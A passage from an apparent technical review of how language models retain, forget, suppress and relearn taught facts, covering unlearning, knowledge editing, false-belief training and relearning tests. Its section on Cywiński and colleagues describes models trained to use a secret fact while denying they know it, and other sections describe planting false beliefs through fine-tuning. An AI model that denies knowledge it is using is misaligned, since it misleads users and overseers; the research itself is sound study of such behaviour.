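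The same researchers also varied how recently a model had learned the material it had to unlearn. They trained models in four stages, which covered following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last, then had the models unlearn them through gradient ascent or one of two gentler methods. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model, for example, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 0.18 when they had come last and by 5.3 to 7.9 when they had come earlier.

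Their mathematical analysis of a simpler, linear model suggests why small differences in training history matter so much. Ordinary training tends to make models more alike on the data they share. Gradient ascent raises the loss instead, and each step multiplies part of the difference between two models by a factor greater than 1. If a difference of 0.01 grows by 10% at each step, it passes 1 after 49 steps.

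An experimenter who tries to suppress a fact immediately after teaching it may therefore find it unusually hard to remove, and might mistake this effect of timing for persistence of the fact itself. Every model in a comparison should have the same gap between teaching and suppression. It is also worth repeating the experiment with the stages in another order before drawing a conclusion about facts in general.

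The number of wordings used in teaching matters as well. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people and authors, either in one wording each or in several paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts by gradient ascent or by subtracting a change in the weights:

new weights = original weights − α × (weights after overtraining on the facts − original weights)

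Overtraining a copy of the model on the facts shows which direction the weights move to store those facts. The subtraction moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount set by α.

The researchers scored each method by how much other knowledge the model kept as it lost the target facts. On their normalised scale, 0.5 means both disappear at the same rate, and higher is better. Compared with teaching one wording, teaching several made unlearning as good or better in 44 of 48 comparisons when the test used new wordings, and in 39 of 48 when it used the wordings from training. When gradient ascent used the same texts that had taught the facts, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights scored 0.52 after learning one wording and 0.60 after learning several.

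The improvement is usually small, and the 48 comparisons are 24 settings scored in two ways, so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests. The direction is still interesting because the paraphrases also taught the facts better. In Llama 2, the average probability of the right answer in a new wording was 0.68 after paraphrased teaching and 0.47 after a single wording. The facts that the model could use more widely were, if anything, easier to remove without harming other facts. A likely reason is that paraphrases lead the model to store one link that serves many wordings, so training against some wordings weakens the fact in all of them. The results are consistent with a single wording leading to more scattered storage, but they do not test this directly.

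Facts from longer texts were harder to remove selectively. When the training text was a short biography that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, most scores were close to 0.5, so unlearning removed both at about the same rate. Writing the biography as separate sentences, one per fact, raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14. Suppressing a fact taught through documents is therefore likely to damage related facts in those documents, so experimenters should test those facts too.

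### Denying a fact while using it

A model's claim not to know a fact is poor evidence that it has stopped using the fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One set of examples paired 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle with answers that always suited a user of one gender. The examples never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it. Other examples trained the model to reply that it had no information when asked about the user's gender.

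To check that the model used the fact, the researchers asked it questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depended on the user's gender but the question did not reveal that gender. The untrained model did no better than guessing. The trained model did about as well as an untrained one that had the gender in its prompt. Another model learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. When the researchers asked that model to give hints about a word of its choice, it tended to choose the secret one.

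These models learned to use the fact and to deny knowing it in the same training run, with examples that rewarded both. In a suppression experiment, the model first learns the fact and then trains only on the denial, so nothing rewards it for continuing to use the fact. The results therefore prove that a model can deny knowing a fact while still using it, but not that suppression usually produces this behavior. They are also a strong reason to include decision questions in the test, because the question "Do you know the user's gender?" alone would not have revealed that the models knew it.

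A model can even learn a false claim from training documents that deny it. Slocum and colleagues had already found that labelling documents as false did little to stop models from believing them. In 2026, researchers tested much more extensive denials with six fabricated claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Each document told the story as true, but the researchers added several sentences before and after it saying that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

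Training Qwen3.5-397B on these documents raised the average share of answers that treated the claims as true from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the documents without the denials raised it to 92.4%. When the model had the original documents in its prompt instead, the figure was only 15.3%, so it could take the denials into account. The researchers call this effect negation neglect. It also occurred when they placed denials around every sentence that mentioned the claim, and when they labelled the claims as fiction.

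The position of the denial made a large difference. When the documents denied a claim directly, as in Sheeran "did not win", the models mostly learned the denial. In the two claims tested this way, belief was 0% for Sheeran's win and 7% for an invented man being a dentist. The model denied the dentist claim in open-ended answers but still sometimes filled a blank with "dentist". Excluding dentistry-related words from the loss reduced belief to 1.6%, so training on "is not a dentist" had apparently taught the model to connect the name with the job.

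For a suppression experiment, "Zorvathine does not melt when cooled" is therefore a much safer response than "The following is false: Zorvathine melts when cooled below -10 °C," which trains the model to produce the entire fact. Even the safer response strengthens the connection between Zorvathine and cooling, which could raise the score on a question that needs only the right word. An experimenter can more safely quote the fact in the prompt, outside the loss. In a small further test, the researchers put a description of the claim in the user's message, excluded it from the loss, and still trained the model on a full document in each response. The model did not come to believe the claim. With the claim already in the message, it could predict the document without storing the claim.

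Another of their experiments resembles suppression more closely. They trained a smaller Qwen model on denied documents about an eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, along with 150 questions whose answers did not accept the claim. The model learned to reject the claim, and it predicted the documents just as well as a model trained without those answers. When the researchers continued training on the documents alone, belief in the eruption quickly returned. Anyone who suppresses a fact while other training data still contain it would probably face the same problem.

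### Replacing false capitals with the true ones

Training on the true statement, which seems the most natural way to suppress a false fact, can restore the right answer without restoring the decisions that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on Qwen models that had learned false capitals. Their setup matched the constructed example, with a clean model that had learned the true capitals and received the same correction. The decisions came from Guess the Capital, in which a fixed rule uses the model's yes-or-no answers to pick one of eight cities.

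In one version of the experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones, and each false capital was the true capital of another country in the set. After 2,048 training steps on true statements, the models preferred the true capital to the false one in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons. But they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. After the same training, the clean models picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

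The false capital was chosen in only 25 of 825 games, when random picks would have produced about 103, so the difference does not mean that the false capitals were still guiding the decisions. In 696 games, the model's answers led to a wrong card even though it preferred the true capital in all five direct probes. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it was not, so its answers contained almost no information.

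It also did badly on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, which the false fact should not affect. Its accuracy there was 39.1%, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models. The models had lost the ability to answer this type of question, at least about these countries. The individual answers therefore suggest that the models were damaged, although the game score alone could give the impression that the false facts had survived correction.

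Part of that damage could have come from the extra training itself, so Tian and Rizoiu compared correction with replay, which means the same amount of further training on material that leaves the false statements out. They calculated how much more correction changed the game accuracy of the falsely trained models than that of the clean ones:

extra effect = (accuracy after correction − accuracy after replay, falsely trained) − (accuracy after correction − accuracy after replay, clean)

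The result was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points in the three runs. Correction did serious harm in all of them, but only to models that had previously received false training. The size of the effect varied widely, and the result comes from a single Qwen model. Correcting Llama and Gemma models made even the clean ones lose their ability to play, so those runs cannot show whether the false training caused the harm.

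The outcome was much milder when the false statements had been added beside the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction brought both the clean and the falsely trained models to a 98.8% preference for the true capital. The game accuracy of the falsely trained models fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they did better than the clean models in some runs and worse in others. A model that never stopped seeing the true capitals may have kept a working version of each fact, which correction could then strengthen. Tian and Rizoiu leave to future work the task of separating this explanation from other possible causes, such as how they assigned the false capitals and how often each one appeared.

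Replay did not remove the false answers. In the version with added statements, the researchers trained the models for 2,048 steps on material that did not mention the affected countries. The models began their answer with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and on 146 after it, and the number rose in every run. In earlier runs, Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama and Gemma also kept giving the false answers under replay, while training on the true statements suppressed them.

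## What later training on other material does to the fact

The false capitals survived 2,048 training steps on text that did not mention those countries. Other taught facts disappear from a model's answers after a few hundred steps. Whether a fact appears to persist depends on the content of the later material and on when the experimenter tests for it.

### Running the test

1. Freeze the held-out questions and grading rules, and score the model right after teaching.
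2. Choose the later training material and remove any text about the fact.
3. Train the taught model and its comparison models on this material in the same order.
4. Ask every question again at many checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

The second step needs a strict filter, because a leftover sentence can refresh the fact or contradict it. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) changed a model to answer that Apple developed Windows Mobile. They removed every later training text that contained the true answer or a content word from the prompt, such as "mobile" or "develop". This discards a lot of harmless text, but the Persian experiment showed how much a filter misses if it removes only sentences that name both the subject and the answer.

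Facts the model knew from pretraining are a useful comparison. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a design that trains a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts and holds back a separate set of well-known ones. A drop in accuracy on the held-back set measures how much old knowledge the training damaged. If those facts fade as fast as the one about Zorvathine, the taught fact is not especially fragile. Comparison models also matter, because any further training can lower general ability. Tian and Rizoiu found that Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.39 points on a broad exam after training on false capitals, but a copy trained on the true capitals lost only 0.31 points less.

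Sparse checkpoints can give a misleading picture of forgetting. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose recall of old facts fell from almost 100% to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93%, and then sank to about 75%. A single test would have overstated the eventual loss at step 30 and understated it at the 93% peak. Palit and colleagues tested every two steps to locate the low point. Later checkpoints can be further apart, for example at steps 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, because forgetting slows down.

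### How injected facts fade during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, while others appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Each appearance raised the log-probability of the facts almost immediately, but it began to fall again soon afterwards.

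To follow the fall, they calculated how much of the gain remained t steps after its peak:

retainability = (log-probability after t steps − log-probability before teaching) ÷ (peak log-probability − log-probability before teaching)

A value of 1 means that the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it has lost it all. If the Zorvathine phrase rises from −11.51 to −0.38 and then slips to −5.81, its retainability is 0.51. Between two later points t₁ and t₂, retainability changed by roughly

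−a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where a is the decay constant. The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. These are the constants for a 7-billion-weight model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining.

| Text to complete | Identical passages | Paraphrased passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sentence combining several facts | 0.20 | 0.15 |

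Training on identical passages raised the log-probability more at first than training on paraphrases, but the gain also faded faster, so after 2,000 steps the two gains were about the same. Gains from paraphrases did not always fade more slowly. After 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, gains on reworded sentences faded equally fast under both kinds of training, and gains on sentences that combined facts faded faster after paraphrases (0.19 against 0.16). The slower fading in other cases is also less impressive than it looks, because paraphrases had produced smaller gains to begin with.

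With batches one sixteenth the size, the model learned more from each appearance of a fact, but Chang and colleagues estimated that it would lose the gain dozens of times sooner, measured in training tokens. This is partly because each step covered one sixteenth as much text. They suggest that if a model forgets a fact before seeing it again, the fact can never become probable enough for the model to give it as an answer, however long training lasts. This would help explain why models know so little about rare subjects.

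### Why surprising facts lasted longest

Some facts fade faster than others. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an early study with the Outlandish texts, compared three versions of the same material. The first contradicted common knowledge, for example by describing clouds as sheep that cry when they miss their tomato cousins. A second, mundane version used the same keywords in a sensible description of a farm, and a third, jumbled version scrambled the words of the first.

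The researchers mixed 200 rewordings of one such text into the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model, then continued fine-tuning without them. The model kept predicting the contradictory keywords for more than 10,000 steps, but forgot both other versions much sooner. Even after only ten presentations, it still predicted some of the keywords 10,000 steps later.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a contradictory fact lasts because learning it changes a small set of weights that ordinary fine-tuning hardly disturbs. The model lost the fact when they deleted the largest 20% of the weight changes that had taught it, but not when they deleted the smallest 90%. The weight changes from learning the fact were also almost at right angles to those from the fine-tuning task, with a cosine of 0.003, while two successive rounds of training on the fact changed the weights in similar directions,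 with a cosine of 0.88.

That second piece of evidence is weak, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to right angles in a space with billions of dimensions. The measurements also cover only the contradictory facts, so they can't explain why the other two kinds faded. And the study tested five facts by asking the model to predict keywords inside the trained paragraphs, which measures how long the model can recite them. Still, an experimenter who teaches only facts like Zorvathine's melting may well overestimate how long an unsurprising fact would last.

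### Edited facts under fine-tuning

Knowledge editing, which includes methods such as AlphaEdit and ROME, can produce a very confident answer that fades quickly. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make the Windows Mobile edit in GPT-2 XL, then fine-tuned the model on filtered web pages.

| Stage | Most likely words after "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
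| After the edit | Apple 99% |
| After 0.4 passes through the web pages | Apple 30%, Intel 18% |
| After 0.8 passes | Intel 18%, Apple 13% |
| After 1.2 passes | Intel 17%, Nokia 5%, Apple 5% |
| After 2 passes | Intel 25%, Nokia 15% |

The edit faded, but the model did not return to its old answer, Microsoft. The same happened with most of the 50 edits tested, where another word of the same type usually replaced the taught answer. Checking whether the old answer has returned is therefore a poor way to test whether the taught one has gone.

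The facts from pretraining held up much better. About 80% of them survived every kind of fine-tuning, although the model had originally given their answers only about 41% probability on average. A high probability right after teaching evidently doesn't guarantee that a fact will last. Wen and Zhang suspect that pretraining facts last because they appeared in many wordings and the model stored them across many layers, but they did not test this by varying the wordings.

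How much later fine-tuning weakens an edit depends heavily on the model and the method. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations. After 1,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2, the edits' success rate was 93.2%. Fine-tuning on commonsense questions cut it to 50.5% with LoRA and to 24.4% with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. In GPT-J edited with MEMIT, LoRA lowered the success rate more, from 99.1% to 84.5%, while full fine-tuning lowered it only to 98.7%.

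In GPT-2 XL, the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits rose from 77.9% to 81.2% after fine-tuning, because some edits that had failed began to work. An average can therefore stay level while the model loses some facts and gains others. Cheng and colleagues also count how many edits worked before fine-tuning but failed after it, and any test of lasting knowledge should count lost facts in the same way.

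The two studies found conflicting results on how to protect an edit. Wen and Zhang kept more edits by fine-tuning only layers far from the edited one. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers. Freezing the layers that hold a fact is therefore not a reliable way to preserve it.

### Twenty facts in a row

Keeping a model up to date means teaching it one new fact after another, which is a harder test of whether earlier facts persist than training on general text. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty invented facts in succession, then asked about the first nineteen. By strict grading, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they taught each fact by repeating a statement, and 46% when they used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

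Most of these facts contradict common knowledge, but that did not keep them from being forgotten. This result probably differs from the one with the Outlandish texts both because the later training material consisted of additional invented facts and because the test required answers to new questions.

Varied prompts alone did not explain the 46%. When O'Neill and colleagues tried distillation with the same prompts, it retained only 13% if the copy with the fact in its prompt wrote the practice answers in advance, and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss, if the model being trained wrote them. Forcing successive LoRA updates into separate directions didn't noticeably help. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it.

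In the twenty-fact sequences, the early and late facts always came in the same form, so the form of either group could have caused the result. To separate the two effects, the researchers taught one original fact in one of two ways, followed it with the same ten facts in one of two ways, and then tested the original. They did this for 24 original facts with three random seeds.

| Original fact taught with | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
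|---|---|---|
| A repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Averaging each column and subtracting gives the effect of the later facts' training data:

(47.8 + 44.2) / 2 − (9.0 + 7.8) / 2 = 37.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 28.9 to 46.3. The same calculation across the rows gives −2.4 points for the original fact's training data, with an interval from −9.2 to 4.1, so any benefit from teaching the original fact well is small at best. Varied examples make a fact more usable when the model learns it, but whether it remains usable depends on how the next ten facts are taught.

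O'Neill and colleagues point out that the repeated statements also moved the weights further, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. Varied examples may therefore protect older facts simply by moving the weights less. A fairer comparison would stop both kinds of training once the weights had moved equally far. If this explanation is right, varied examples would still be a good choice of training data, but smaller updates might work as well.

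The fall to 46% could also reflect general damage to the model, since training on the sequence of varied examples lowered its score on unrelated questions too. When the researchers put the twenty taught facts back into the prompt, that model answered 77.4% of application and composition questions correctly. It could still use most facts when they were in the prompt, so general damage explains only part of the fall.

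For the repeated statements, the wrong answers are the best evidence that later facts interfered with earlier ones. For facts on which the model missed every question, 225 of the 327 wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later. A general loss of ability would be unlikely to produce that particular mistake.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues offered a mechanism in October 2026 that could produce such errors. They built a memory of two layers, small enough to analyse with equations. Each fact has an answer and a key, which plays the part of the question:

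k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The vector μ is the same for every fact, e is unique to each fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. For facts about metals, μ would correspond to "is a metal that melts when" and e to the name Zorvathine. The first layer turns the key into an internal representation, h = W₁k. Normalisation then rescales h to a fixed length, as in ordinary language models, and the second layer turns the result into a probability for each possible answer.

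The possible answers form two lists. Half of the old facts have answers from list 1 and half from list 2. After learning them all, the memory trains only on new facts, whose answers all come from list 2. At first its errors on the new facts have one thing in common, which is too little probability on list 2. Because all keys share μ, correcting this error moves the representation of every old fact in the same direction too:

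change in h per unit of training time = −α × average error on the new facts

After training on list 2, the model gives answers from list 2 even when asked about facts from list 1, and its recall of those facts drops sharply. But the training has hardly changed the differences between the representations of those facts, so the information needed to tell them apart is still there.

The size of the common push, s, then follows this equation:

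ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here σ is the size of a new fact's own part, which is the part of its representation that the push does not account for, and d is the number of entries in the representation. γ_shared measures how strongly the push favors the correct new answer over the model's current prediction, and γ_own measures the same for the fact's own part. The push grows while it helps the model answer the new facts, and shrinks once it interferes with what the model has learned about each of them.

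| Stage | γ_shared | γ_own | Push | Old facts from list 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of new training | positive | negative | grows | recall collapses |
| New facts partly learned | near zero | crosses zero | peaks | recall is lowest |
| New facts learned | near zero | positive | shrinks | recall partly returns |

Normalisation causes the reversal. It fixes the length of the representation, so a larger shared push shrinks the part specific to each fact. This helps at first, when those parts point to wrong answers, but once they point to right ones it hurts, and training reduces the push. Without normalisation, the equation simplifies to ds/dt = αγ_shared, which has no term that reduces the push, and recall never recovered in simulations.

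Slow erosion has a different cause. Each new key resembles some old keys slightly more than others, so training on it moves their representations in ways that differ from fact to fact. Nothing reverses these small movements, so they accumulate. At the low point, the small memory recalled 17% of the old list 1 facts, and deleting the common push raised this to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, recall had returned to 55%, but deleting the push raised it only to 91%, with erosion accounting for the remaining 9%.

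Palit and colleagues found the same behavior in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which they trained from scratch on biographies of 4,000 invented people and then on 500 new ones. When recall had collapsed to its lowest point, the model recalled 12% of the old list 1 facts, but for 86% it still ranked the right answer first among the answers on that list. When the new answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly instead of collapsing.

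Recall of the old facts was lowest anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but always when the model had learned 36–44% of the new facts. With only 125 new people, the low point came at 89%. The step number alone therefore gives little idea of which stage the model has reached, so it helps to plot recall of the old facts alongside learning of the new ones.

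### The same test in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues designed the small memory and the biographies to make the collapse happen. For a less artificial test, they used OLMo 2 1B and 422 real facts that the model already got right in most cases. They fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of new facts. One gave invented people randomly chosen employers, cities and languages. The other named the makers of real products, where the product often gives a clue to its maker, as a car model does.

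Recall of the old facts rose from 87% before this training to about 93% in the first 30 steps, then fell. It rose at first because training on factual statements made the model more likely to answer with a name instead of another word.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after removing one direction | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% |
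| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% |

The old facts about invented people partly returned although the model never saw them again, while those about real products kept declining. The researchers' explanation is that a common push can never help the model choose between randomly assigned employers but can keep helping it match cars with carmakers, so training on products does not undo it.

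For the fourth column, they took the total change in each weight matrix and removed its strongest single direction, which should contain most of the common push. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on recall. The edit also undid some of the new learning. With invented people at step 400, recall of the new facts fell from 90% to 40%. Still, the edit seems to do more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. In the product runs, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts when it knew 66% of the new ones, while the unedited model had recalled only 72% when it knew as many new facts.

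The evidence for the collapse and for the effect of the edit is convincing in this model. The explanation of why only one set of facts allowed recovery is more tentative, because the two sets also differed in other ways and Palit and colleagues tested no other pretrained model. They expect recovery to be weaker on real data. The models' wrong answers in O'Neill and colleagues' study are consistent with a push towards newer facts, but the researchers did not look for such a push inside the models.

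### The bushfire count

A model can also lose the exact content of a false belief but keep making wrong decisions based on it. In the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Facebook posts that misreported 24 charges as more than 180 arson arrests. The posts made up less than 2% of the training text. For other copies of the model, they replaced the posts with corrected versions or neutral text.

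The researchers asked three models of each kind 16 questions about the number of people charged, once about a quarter of the way through training and again at the end. They then applied a fixed rule that compared the number in each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100. The true count is below both, so a reply above either one counts as a wrong decision.

Among the models trained on the misleading posts, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the replies that had been 183 became 133, which leads to the same two decisions.

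The rise is not good evidence that the posts' effect was growing, because wrong decisions rose even more under neutral training, from 55 to 68, and the gap between the two groups narrowed from 23 to 18. The neutrally trained models also often answered 133 without having read the posts. At the end, the models trained on misleading posts made 86 wrong decisions, compared with 68 after neutral training and 48 after corrected posts, which suggests a lasting effect. The 96 decisions are not independent, since each reply counts twice and the replies come from three models. No model in any group gave the true count at the end.

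Because the posts combined an inflated number with a false claim about arrests, Tian and Rizoiu ran another experiment to separate the two. They wrote passages with each combination of number and wording, trained three models on each version, and asked each model four questions.

| Training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
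| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Neutral text | 0% | 0% |

The models learned the number and the arrest claim separately, so one could fade without the other, but this experiment tested each model only once and can't show which lasts longer. The arrest claim also replaced the true one. Models that read about 24 people charged described them as charged in at least half of their answers, while models that read about 24 arrests never did. On twelve other questions, the arrest claim appeared more often than the number. It appeared in 14 and 16 of 36 answers from the two groups trained on it, while 183 appeared in 4 of 36 from each group trained on that count.

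## Telling an erased fact from a hidden one

A model that no longer answers any question about Zorvathine may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact without bringing it up. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of loss. Imagine that a coin toss had decided, before any training, whether Zorvathine melts on cooling or on warming. If the fact is erased, nobody can tell from the final weights how the coin landed:

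I(final weights; answer) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Nobody can calculate it for billions of weights, so researchers look for traces of the fact instead. Some tests take a single measurement, and others require retraining the model or examining its activations. These tests can find a trace, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

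### Log-probability after the answers stop

The test that takes the least compute needs no training. It measures what fraction of the rise in the taught sentence's log-probability remains, which Chang and colleagues call retainability. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in a row by repeated statements, in three runs. In 54 cases, each a single fact in a single run, the model failed every question about the fact, and the median retainability across those cases was 69%. Teaching with varied examples left only three such cases, too few for a comparison.

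Newer facts seem to have replaced the older ones, since 68.8% of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. But the remaining 69% could be only a lingering preference for the training wording, which was nearly the same as the measured sentence. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the answers.

A better method is to measure only the probability of the answer and compare it across different names. Suppose that after "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when", the model gives "cooled" a probability of 0.05. If it gives "cooled" 0.04 after an invented metal name it has never seen, it has mostly learned to expect cooling for strange metals. If the probability after the unseen name is 0.001, the model connects cooling with Zorvathine in particular. The experimenter should also try wordings that share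 little with the training sentence.

Comparing right and wrong answers helps too. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested how well 20 measures could distinguish 30 models that had learned a set of facts from 30 that had not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The probability of the answer scored 0.816, and the probability of a reworded answer scored only 0.707. The truth ratio, which compares the right answer with wrong ones, scored 0.947, but it was unreliable after they retrained the models.

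A fact may still be in the model even when the log-probability of its training sentence has fallen to the level of a model that never learned it, because suppression data lower the probability of that exact sentence. In the case of the invented authors, suppression made the opening of the sentence less likely, but the names survived. Scoring the answer separately from the opening avoids mistaking this kind of suppression for erasure.

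### Relearning savings

If part of a fact remains, the model should need less training to relearn it. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory this way in 1885, and Zhou adapted the idea to single facts in a language model.

Fast relearning is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret returned after one to three training steps, depending on which part of the model the researchers had edited, but the unedited model took two steps to reach the same threshold.

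Zhou's comparison uses the three matched histories, in which the model learned the right answer (Learned), was trained on the name and answer only separately (Control), or learned a wrong answer (Wrong). The models then trained on a stream of about 3,000 other new facts. After 100 steps on this stream, Zhou copied the model and retrained the copy on one fact at a time, using two new sentences such as "Update registry: Myrorak has element zoridium." The test prompts used still other wordings.

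The score is the log-odds L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the right answer's share of the total probability the model gives to the eight possible answers. Zhou also used this score to check the histories. If the model gives "zoridium" a probability of 0.002 and the eight answers 0.010 in total, p is 0.20 and L is −1.39. Dividing by the total cancels out changes that scale all eight probabilities equally, such as a growing tendency to start with some other word. The gain is the rise in L during retraining, and the savings are the difference in gain between two histories. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

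| History | p before | L before | p after two updates | L after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Control | 0.15 | −1.73 | 0.47 | −0.12 | 1.61 |

Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, then subtracted the Control average from the Learned average. The savings were 0.177 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The three seeds gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and all three confidence intervals were above zero. Retraining therefore multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large when the model had once learned the fact.

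The Wrong history gave no advantage over Control (−0.002 nats). Practice in answering the question therefore does not seem to explain the savings, although the competing wrong answer could have hidden a small benefit from practice. In this second experiment, Learned again beat Control by about the same amount, 0.170 nats, but the interval was above zero in only two of the three seeds.

The effect is small in practice. New facts needed a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates before the right answer had a 90% probability. Learned facts reached that level about 0.69 of an update sooner than Control facts, which is roughly 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact. That percentage is less certain than the result in nats, because the new facts were a separate set that Zhou could not match one by one with the others.

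Forgetting was also partial. Before retraining, Learned facts were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of Control facts, more than twice the savings. Subtracting each history's starting point removes this lead, but a fact that starts higher may also rise at a different rate. When Zhou compared facts that started from the same level, the savings were 0.22 to 0.26 nats, so the lead doesn't appear to explain them.

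Attempts to make the model forget more completely failed. Training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate cut the lead to about 0.09 nats, but it ruined the model's ability to predict text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a fact that has vanished from the model's behavior would still take less training to relearn than a new one. All the results come from one model with 1.5 billion weights.

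Positive savings over a matched history show that learning this particular link left something in the weights, but not that the model could state the fact without being taught it again. Finding no savings is weaker evidence, because an effect smaller than one update is easy to miss. The test also fails if the model still knows the fact well. With no later training, Zhou measured savings of −4.89 nats, because the Learned facts had almost no room to improve.

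### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A more demanding test tries to bring the fact back without teaching it again. Deeb and Roger split the facts that a model was supposed to have lost into two sets, retrained the model on one set, and asked about the other. If one general change was blocking both sets, such as a tendency to avoid the subject, retraining on the first set could undo that change and let the model recall the second.

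The facts used for retraining and the facts used for testing must be independent, so that learning one set doesn't help a model guess the other. Suppose the experimenter suppresses facts about 100 invented metals that all melt when cooled, then retrains the model on 80 of them. The model could infer that the other 20 also melt when cooled, even if it had never learned about them. Assigning each metal's behavior at random prevents this. The experimenter must also keep every rewording of a test fact out of the retraining set. The best check is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned any of the facts and see whether it improves on the test facts.

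Deeb and Roger tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and questions about dangerous knowledge. They tried three ways of removing facts: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on material to keep, training on random wrong answers, and RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted subject. The retraining set had 628 multiple-choice questions and the test set had 157. They measured

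recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

When unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, it hid most of the knowledge from pretraining instead of erasing it. The recovery rate for these facts was at least 88% with every method. That rate is somewhat too high because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the rate would be 88%. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80%.

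The results were quite different for facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove them. Recovery was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% probably means that the retraining recovered almost nothing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow, easily reversed changes. This was only one dataset, but it resembles most experiments with invented facts more closely than the data behind the 88% figure does.

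The test can detect fine-tuned facts that are still in the model. To confirm this, Deeb and Roger trained only the lower half of a model's layers on birthdays until the model answered 98% correctly. They then trained only the upper half to stop giving some of those birthdays while keeping the rest. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, although the lower half still held them. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

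### What later retraining studies found

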